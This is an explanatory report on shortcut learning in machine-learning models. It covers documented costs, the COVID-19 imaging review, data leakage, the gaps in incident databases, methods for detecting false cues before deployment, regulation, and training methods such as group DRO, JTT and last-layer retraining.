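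| Dutch childcare benefit model | Yes | Citizenship | Suspected; discrimination established | €2.75 million fine | Partly; the fine also covered records and searches |
| Earnest student-loan model | Yes | College's default rate | Alleged discrimination, not a shortcut | $2.5 million settlement | No; it covered several practices |
| Zillow Offers | Yes | None identified | Not tested | $304 million write-down | No |

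The recorded sums of money come from the Zillow, Dutch benefits office and Earnest cases, none of which is a demonstrated shortcut. The only recorded death also comes from a case in which nobody tested whether the system relied on a particular cue. Of the demonstrated shortcuts, only those in the Epic sepsis model and the Cylance antivirus were in products on the market, and only the one in the Epic model has a recorded cost, which is a calculated workload.

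This pattern exists partly because researchers can most easily test whether a model relies on a cue when they built the model themselves or its code is public, and those models usually have no customers who could be harmed. An outsider can't, for example, rerun Zillow's model with one input changed.

Public records also cover some kinds of damage better than others. Listed companies have to tell investors about large losses, and regulators publish their fines, but hospitals don't routinely publish how long nurses spend on alerts. The table is therefore poor evidence either that shortcuts do little damage or that they cause losses as large as Zillow's.

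### The COVID-19 imaging papers

Research is the only area where reviewers have tried to count the losses systematically. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) searched medical databases and preprint servers for every paper from January 1 to October 3, 2020 that presented a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans.

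The search found 2,212 papers. The reviewers kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and 319 after reading the full texts. They then checked whether each paper described its method well enough to be reproduced. Deep-learning papers had to meet eight required items from a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and papers using older methods had to score at least 6 out of 36 on a different scale. Two reviewers judged each paper independently. Only 61 passed, or 62 in the version published in 2021.

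Roberts and colleagues assessed the 61 papers with a standard tool for judging bias in a study's patients, inputs, outcomes and analysis. They rated 54 as having a high risk of bias in at least one of these areas, and the other seven as having an unclear risk in at least one. Thirteen papers reported external validation, but in one of them the researchers had unknowingly tested the model on images from its training data. The reviewers concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use.

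A high risk of bias means that the evidence doesn't justify trusting a model's reported accuracy, but the model could still work. The 258 papers that failed the documentation check may also include good models. Roberts and colleagues say the check excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals.

It is unclear how much of this waste came from shortcuts. The most likely source is a set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five, which 16 of the 61 papers used for comparison with COVID-19 patients. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could do well by what Roberts and colleagues call "merely detecting children vs. adults." They did not rerun the 16 papers' models on patients of similar ages, so these shortcuts are only suspected. They also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and a colleague removed the lungs from the images. Models could still identify which dataset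 an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. The public data therefore contained false cues, but the experiment does not show which published models used them.

Many of the papers would have been unusable anyway. Some had too few COVID-19 patients, and 23 of the 37 deep-learning papers gave no confidence intervals for their accuracy. Public datasets also contained copies of one another, so researchers could train and test on the same images without knowing it. The review doesn't estimate the hours or money spent. The total of 2,212 papers would be a bad measure of the waste, since most of them weren't about the reviewers' question.

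### Leakage in 648 papers

Kapoor and Narayanan's published count listed 294 papers affected by data leakage, in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reached 648 papers in 30 fields in its May 2024 update.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 41 papers in which other researchers had reported errors in their own fields, and sorted the errors by type. They did not examine all 648 papers themselves. They present their count as a lower bound because different fields use different words for the same mistakes, which makes a systematic search difficult. Most of the reviews they drew on also checked only the text of the papers, which misses errors in the code. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that the updated figure is a vast underestimate.

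The newer total of 648 papers draws on 19 more sources than the earlier total of 294, so the rise doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common. One review of legal research contributed 156 papers, almost a quarter of the newer total. The list also includes 16 papers from the COVID-19 review, so its total overlaps with that review's count.

Most entries on the list describe faults that don't necessarily involve a false cue, such as having no separate test data, so 648 is not a count of shortcuts either. Only seven of the 41 sources report what the list calls illegitimate features, meaning inputs the model should not have had.

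Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil war prediction shows more clearly how leakage can harm a field. They found 12 papers on civil war prediction that tested their models on held-out data and shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, and those same four contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. All four had appeared in leading journals, and readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone. The field lost its main evidence that the newer methods were better, though the corrected results can still help people choose a method.

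### Why incident databases miss shortcuts

Databases of AI failures are the obvious place to look for costs outside research. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI, mostly news articles that contributors submit and editors check. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, held 9,218. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the AI Incident Database's incidents.

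Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognize it as an AI failure. A record of it has to survive and reach someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, fewer than 2% of all harms would get into the database.

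Errors caused by a shortcut will often fail at the first or second filter. If an X-ray model misses a patient's pneumonia because of a hospital tag, the patient may come back sicker and get the diagnosis then. A doctor who looks up the earlier result will see only one miss, and every detector misses some cases. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. The device is clearly wrong, but no report about a single patient could show it. A fatal car crash, by contrast, passes all six filters easily.

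Most organizations also have no duty to report. Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents. The EU's law doesn't require authorities to publish the reports, and the two state laws cover only a handful of leading AI developers and very severe events. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with US Securities and Exchange Commission filings by the companies that had supplied or used the systems, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. US law requires these filings to cover what matters to investors, so companies can leave out harms that cost them nothing.

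A duty to report would not be enough. In the US, medical device manufacturers must already tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Babic and colleagues examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Two reports recorded a death, neither with any indication that the device was responsible. The system gave manufacturers no way to report that a model was performing worse because its patients differed from those in its training data. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, so nobody could have used them to find a model that failed at particular hospitals.

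Even a well-documented incident seldom reveals which cue a model used. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyzed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and accepted earlier criticism that news reports lack the technical detail developers would need to avoid the same mistake. The database had started asking the responsible organizations for their own accounts, but only 5.8% of new incidents included one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that outsiders can't analyze the causes of incidents when developers keep their records private.

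The database's editors have tried to fill this gap with expert judgment. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe a scheme in which specialists infer a likely technical cause, such as biased training data, and mark it as "known" or "potential." Experts without access to the model can't confirm a suspected shortcut.

The Cylance antivirus was an exception because customers ran it on their own computers. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that its researchers could feed files directly to the scoring software and see how the scores changed. The case reached the databases, but someone searching for shortcuts could easily miss it because AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it under "Adversarial Example". AVID's entry, *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023), gives no cost.

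The COVID-19 review is also in the AI Incident Database, as incident 535. Its several dozen flawed models share one entry, as many as a single car crash would get, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many models have failed.

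## How can a shortcut be found before a model is used?

Incident reports rarely include which cue a model relied on, so the best time to look for a shortcut is before the model is deployed. Testers can first examine the data, before a model exists, and then run tests that need a trained model, data from elsewhere or a way to edit the inputs. The early checks take little effort, but they can only identify suspected shortcuts.

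### Auditing the data

A model can use a cue as a shortcut only if the cue helps to predict the answer and the model can detect it. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), present a procedure called G-AUDIT. It scores each attribute recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, on both conditions.

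The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the answer:

utility = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known

In the invented two-hospital example, knowing the hospital cut the model's average penalty by 0.128, which is the hospital's utility before rescaling. G-AUDIT puts this figure on a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusts it for chance, much as BiasSeeker does for packet fields.

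The second score, detectability, measures how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the image. It is easy to overestimate when the attribute is correlated with the diagnosis. In *Data AUDIT*, which describes an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) made up an attribute that left no trace in the images and assigned it more often to malignant moles. Networks still predicted it well above chance because they used visible signs of malignancy. When the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the apparent detectability disappeared.

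Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, which they sorted into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

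The size of a photograph has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. Networks could still detect the original size after researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions.

To find out how much damage a cue with a utility of only 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark with a similar utility to the images, trained models on them, and then reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images. The AUC dropped by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the link is unlikely to reverse completely in a real clinic.

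Earlier researchers had reported that the rulers beside some moles were a cue for melanoma. The ISIC audit left rulers out, but Pavlak and colleagues included them when auditing HAM10000, a smaller collection of skin images from two sites. They ranked rulers third among their concerns, behind image source and skin tone and ahead of surgical ink.

An audit can show that a cue is available, but it can't show whether a model uses it. A real sign of disease would also score highly on both measures, so an expert has to judge whether each attribute is a shortcut. A larger limitation is that G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone recorded. Drenkow and colleagues say it would have detected the watermarks and chest drains that other researchers found by inspecting images, but that holds only if the dataset records which images contain them.

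Test data need the same scrutiny. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises checking for unexpected links in subsets of the test data, such as one between the type of slide scanner and the patient's age.

### Trying to pass the test without the skill

A tester can next check whether a deliberately simple model does well on the same test, as counting packets did on the Kitsune intrusion detector's benchmark. The tester can also try a powerful model on inputs that lack the relevant information. Pavlak and colleagues cite work by Bissoto and colleagues, who removed potentially relevant features from skin images and measured whether a model could still classify the lesions.

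A high score from a simple baseline model shows only that a shortcut is available. A low score is weak evidence that there is no shortcut, because a false cue may be too complicated for a simple model to detect.

### Testing subgroups

A tester who already suspects a cue can test the model only on cases that share it, so the cue can't help the model tell them apart. Tumor-slide models were tested this way within groups of similar tumors. The tester needs a record of which cases have the cue, and enough of those cases for a precise estimate. If a model is right on 27 of 30 patients in a subgroup, its accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

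Studies of commercial products often leave these results out. According to ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld*, researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies, about 14%, reported both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's performance for that group. For 135 of the products, they found only one validation study. The review covered sex, age, and race or ethnicity, but even a study that reported results for all three could miss a shortcut based on a hospital tag.

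### Testing in a new place

Across many models and datasets, models that are more accurate on data like their training data also tend to be more accurate on data from new settings. Developers often assume that the model with the best score on familiar data will also do best in new settings. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the overall trend can hide large groups of cases where higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy in new settings.

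Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection. Across the models, accuracy on the training collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a method called OODSelect to search the fifth collection for a subset in which this correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, or 77%, for which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training collections tended to have lower accuracy on this subset.

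They repeated the search on other data. For each new setting, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| New setting | Cases | Largest subset where better models tended to do worse | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 1,800 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 944 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 944 |
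| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 710 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 2,980 |
| Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 4,200 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 2,804 |

A search for a negative correlation in a large dataset can find one by luck, so the researchers chose each subset with one group of models and checked it with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the chosen subsets weren't simply the hardest cases.

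In Jarvis's article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, describes the result more strongly, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." Those percentages are the rounded sizes of the smallest and largest subsets in the table. A correlation of −0.3 means that models with better average performance tended to do worse on a subset, but it doesn't show that the best model did worst there.

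The correlation also doesn't show how much worse they did. Suppose one group makes up 77% of patients. Model 1 is right for 70% of that group and 60% of everyone else, while model 2 is right for 69% and 75%. Model 2 is one percentage point worse for most patients, but its overall accuracy is higher (70.4% against 67.7%), so a hospital might reasonably choose it.

The study also doesn't demonstrate a shortcut, because the researchers didn't identify and change a cue. False cues would explain the pattern, but differences in labeling might too. If two hospitals label borderline X-rays differently, the models that best learned the first hospital's labeling habits will do worst on those X-rays at the second. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or an enlarged central chest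 area. A hospital comparing two products could check such groups separately, but it could not easily repeat the full search, which needs hundreds of models and labeled local data.

### When both places share the shortcut

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the cue predicts the outcome differently at the new site. Suppose two hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients. At each hospital, 40% of 500 portable X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 5% of 500 X-rays from the radiology department. A model that detects only the type of scanner will have an AUC of 0.75 at both hospitals, so a test at the second will seem to confirm the result from the first. Among portable X-rays alone, the model's AUC is 0.50, which is no better than chance, and it would do no better at either hospital if that hospital started using portable scanners for everyone.

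To test for a suspected shortcut, the tester needs a site where the cue is absent or has a different link to the disease, or has to break the link artificially. A more distant hospital may not help if the cue comes from standard medical care, like a chest drain.

### Changing the cue

*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes a two-step audit. The auditor first tests a model on independent data to find out whether something is wrong, then changes the data or the model to confirm or reject a particular explanation.

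For a cue that the tester can edit, the most direct method is to add it to images that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for this test:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added / images tested

The test uses only images that lack the cue and that the model had put in another class. Suppose a model classifies 200 untagged X-rays as clear, then classifies 170 of them as pneumonia after the tester pastes hospital A's tag onto each one. The score is the fraction that switched, 0.85. The researchers counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

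Those cut-offs suit an experiment with planted cues but are too lenient for a hospital. A model with a score of 0.05 would count as normal, yet in this example the tag would cause false diagnoses for 10 of the 200 patients. The score also doesn't count changes that leave the verdict the same, such as a rise in estimated risk from 10% to 40%, so a tester should record the model's output as well.

The edit itself can change a model's output, so the tester should also paste a meaningless tag of the same size onto the same X-rays and check whether the output changes as much.

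Pavlak and colleagues used a harsher version of the test. They trained models on skin images in which pictures of malignant moles were more likely to have visible compression artifacts, then tested them on images in which only the pictures of benign moles had them. As the link between artifacts and malignancy in the training data grew stronger, the models' AUC quickly fell below 0.5.

Testers can demonstrate a shortcut by changing the cue, but only if they have thought of that cue and can edit it. A metal token is easy to cover, but a particular scanner's noise is harder to remove because it runs through the whole image. Software that generates altered images might help. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that modifies chest X-rays so that testers can look for shortcuts. It warns that earlier image generators sometimes added false details, and that radiologists had not evaluated those generators'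 output. If a generated image contains an unintended change, the tester can't tell which change affected the diagnosis.

### Can a heat map reveal an unknown cue?

Explanation methods seem able to reveal cues that nobody suspects. For example, a tester might notice a bright patch over a hospital tag on a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this works by planting cues (a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They therefore knew which models relied on which cue.

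Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when the tester knew about it and looked at images that contained it, but they also highlighted it for models that didn't use it. On the hand X-rays, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The four heat-map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not. The methods performed poorly on the blur in either case.

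The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
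|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led people to reject the shortcut model when they had not been warned. Heat maps helped somewhat, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3 while the normal model's stayed at 4, but a neutral rating wouldn't stop a company from releasing the model. When people had been told what to look for, they rejected the shortcut model only with the method that measures the importance of named concepts. That method can't reveal an unknown cue because someone has to name the concept first.

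*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Both papers compare explanations from models that rely on a planted cue with explanations from models that don't. A tester with one finished model has no version known to be free of the cue to compare it with, so a method could do well in such an experiment and still be of little use in practice.

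Later work gives further reasons for caution. *RoentMod* cites studies in which heat maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced a model's learned settings with random ones. Such a map must mostly reflect the image, since random settings contain nothing the model learned. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks and image lightness, argues that explanations respond to how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is for the task. That would explain the false alarms over the tag.

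*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that most people who use heat maps inspect them one image at a time and assume that a human could see the cue. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, but doctors generally can't say which features reveal it. Rare cues are also easy to miss. If a cue appears in 2% of images, a tester who looks at 50 randomly chosen maps has a 36% chance of never encountering it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead summarizes the maps from a whole dataset, and reports detecting shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images.

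Even an accurate summary only identifies a possible shortcut, and it can identify the wrong one, as Trustee did with three bytes in the VPN data. The possible shortcut therefore still has to be tested. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) does this by intervening on the regions that its maps identify, inside a trained model, and checking whether performance changes.

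### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act and US guidance on medical devices and bank models all call for work that could reveal a shortcut, but none requires a specific test for one. FDA staff helped develop G-AUDIT, but its use isn't compulsory. In draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA recommended that manufacturers test on data independent of the training data and report performance for relevant subgroups. A manufacturer could do both and still miss a shortcut based on a cue that all its test sites share.

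The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) to check that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also recommended sensitivity analysis where appropriate, which means making small changes to the inputs and checking that the output responds as expected. A bank that changed an applicant's email provider in this way would be running a cue-alteration test, but the guidance did not specifically tell banks to look for false cues.

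The EU's AI Act comes closer, and its duties will be legally binding. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and their systems must be appropriately accurate and robust. A hospital tag that causes missed diagnoses arguably counts as such a bias, though the act doesn't specify how to find it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

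## Can training or better data remove a shortcut?

Developers can often make a model rely much less on a cue they know about by changing the data or the training method. It is harder to show that the model hasn't switched to another cue. Most of these training methods require someone to record which examples contain the cue, at least for a small part of the data.

### Collecting the data again

*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform for changing a network experiment with a few lines of code and rerunning it on many machines. The team used it to build detectors for password-guessing attacks on a web server. They trained four kinds of model on traffic from a university campus and tested them on traffic between commercial cloud services.

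All four models had a perfect F1 score on the campus data but scored only 0.56 to 0.66 in the cloud. Trustee, the program that builds a readable copy of a model, showed that they relied almost entirely on the time-to-live value. Nearly all the campus machines that produced normal traffic had the same value. In the cloud, normal traffic had other values, so the models classified it as attacks.

The researchers collected new data with a wider mix of machines. The models then relied on the window-size field in the server's first reply, which shows how much data the server is ready to receive. An attack might affect this field, but only weakly, so the researchers considered it a second shortcut. In the next round, they made the attack tool open a separate connection for each password guess and added more varied normal traffic.

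| Model | Cloud F1, original data | After first change | After second change | Campus F1, after second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| TabNet (neural network for tables) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The models now relied mainly on packet sizes, which are a plausible sign of repeated login attempts. Beltiukov and colleagues say they can't rule out other remaining shortcuts. They had also used the poor cloud scores to help decide that the window size was a shortcut, so the cloud was no longer a fully independent test by the last round. The second change altered several things at once, so removing the window-size cue may not account for all of the improvement.

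Simpler remedies were less reliable. Doubling the data without changing how it was collected gave cloud scores of 0.51 to 0.57. Deleting the time-to-live field raised TabNet's score to 0.87 but lowered gradient boosting's to 0.55. After the first change, deleting the identified cue gave the two neural networks scores of 0.91 and 0.89, close to those from new data, while the two tree-based models scored only 0.58 and 0.63.

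### When balancing the data works

In the invented two-hospital example, 400 of hospital A's 1,000 scans and 20 of hospital B's 1,000 show pneumonia. If the developer makes the pneumonia rate equal in both sets of scans, the hospital tag no longer predicts the disease, and neither does anything else that only identifies the hospital, such as scanner noise. Balancing by hospital is therefore better than blacking out the tag, which leaves those other traces in place. But it doesn't help with cues within a hospital, such as a portable scanner used for the sickest patients.

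Balancing can also waste a lot of data. The developer could keep only 30 of hospital B's 980 clear scans if discarding scans were the way to reach a disease rate of 40% there. The developer could instead keep every scan and give the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis equal total weight. Each of B's 20 sick patients would then count 25 times, and a large network may memorise them.

More careful sampling can remove a cue that data collection introduced, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of water birds. It won't remove the link between water birds and water, so a developer has to deliberately look for exceptions. If the training target is wrong, as in the model that predicted medical spending, the developer has to change it.

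### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) over all n examples:

average loss = (1/n) × sum of the losses on all examples

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, divides the examples into groups, usually one for each combination of cue and answer. It then minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

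worst-group loss = maximum over groups g of [(1/n_g) × sum of the losses in group g]

Here n_g is the number of examples in the group. In the two-hospital example, a model that uses only the tag scores better under ordinary training than one that gives every scan the overall 21% risk. But the tag model gives B's sick patients a 2% risk, for a cross-entropy loss of 3.91 in that group, while the other model's worst-group loss is 1.56. Group DRO therefore ranks the second model higher, and it ranks a model that gives everyone a 50% risk higher still, with a worst-group loss of 0.69. A hospital therefore shouldn't read the output of a model trained with group DRO as a patient's actual risk without recalibrating it.

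In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show water birds on land. They also tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the model had to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people in CelebA are men.

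With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. The network had fitted every training example almost perfectly, so no group had a high training loss for group DRO to reduce. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly.

Group DRO worked much better when training stopped early, before the network could memorise the rare examples. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy was 93.2% and 91.8%, compared with 97.3% and 94.8% for ordinary training with the usual settings. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so it can't be used when nobody has recorded the cue.

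### Learning from the first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labeling the whole training set. Their method, JTT, briefly trains an ordinary model and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model that gives those examples extra weight, λ:

total loss = λ × (sum of losses on the listed examples) + (sum of losses on the rest)

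A model that relies on a cue tends to fail where the cue misleads. Suppose the first model labels every scan from hospital A "pneumonia" and every scan from hospital B "clear". Its mistakes are A's 600 clear scans and B's 20 pneumonia scans. The second model is trained with each of those mistakes weighted by λ. If λ is 5, the weighted pneumonia rates are 12% at A and 9% at B, so the hospital tag is almost useless for predicting pneumonia. If λ is 50, the rates are 1% and 51%, and the second model could learn the reverse shortcut, associating pneumonia with hospital B.

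Developers must choose λ, the weight given to examples the first model got wrong, and Liu and colleagues do this with a smaller validation set that has group labels. Across four tasks, Just Train Twice (JTT) raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The examples the first model got wrong can also include mislabeled ones, and giving those extra weight would teach the second model errors.

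### Retraining the last layer

A network's earlier layers turn an image into a set of features, and its last layer weights and combines them to produce an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn the right features but give the wrong ones too much weight. One network trained on Waterbirds could recognise the birds but relied too much on the backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on ordinary test pictures to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

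Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps a trained model's earlier layers and trains a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This takes little computing power, and only the small dataset needs group labels.

Retraining only the last layer fails if the network never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images that paired a simple cue (a handwritten 0 or 1) with a harder task (telling cars from trucks). When the cue matched the answer in every training image, they couldn't recover the harder feature well from the network. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) concluded from medical data that the method can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

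### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses differences between sources of data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The changing percentage is a hint that grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow, but this hint is lost when the pictures are shuffled together.

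IRM keeps the sources, or "environments", separate and minimises

sum over environments of [average loss + λ × (slope)²]

The slope measures how fast the loss in that environment would change if the model's output were scaled up or down slightly. It is zero when no such scaling would help. If the slope is zero in every environment, then by this test the model is using a rule that suits them all.

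Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with two quantities, one that causes the answer and one that results from it, as a chest drain results from a pneumothorax. The best coefficient for predicting the answer from its cause is 1 in two environments with different amounts of noise. The best coefficient for predicting it from its consequence is 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other, so the consequence is an unstable predictor.

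Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a record of where each example came from, but nobody has to name the cue. It can remove a cue only if the cue's link with the answer varies between those sources, so it may keep one that comes from standard medical practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also constructs a simple setting in which IRM selects a model that generalises worse. Even an invariant rule can look unstable in a limited sample.

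### How much do the methods help?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared several methods on the same tasks. The results below list worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the false cue is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
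| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% | 55.6% / 92.1% |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 69.3% / 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 69.9% / 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Accuracy in the worst group rises by a large amount, while average accuracy mostly falls by a few points. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they measure accuracy when the cue still works. If the cue stops matching the right answer after deployment, a model that doesn't rely on it may also be more accurate on average.

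These are well-known test problems with one known cue. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and gave each method, including ordinary training, the same number of attempts to find good settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the developers have no group labels, so Group DRO and last-layer retraining have to balance the answers instead of the groups.

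| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | JTT | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4% | 64.1% | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 59.9% | 64.5% | 60.1% | 66.2% |

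Last-layer retraining had the best average but beat ordinary training on only six of the 12 datasets. Nearly half of its average gain came from CheXpert, where Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to uneven numbers of patients and diagnoses, not a spurious correlation. They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which could mean more false alarms in a hospital.

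How developers pick the final model can matter as much as the training method. Across six datasets, choosing the version with the best overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points compared with the best possible choice. Choosing by accuracy on whichever class the model classified least accurately, such as "sick" or "healthy", lowered it by only 1.8 points and needed no group labels.

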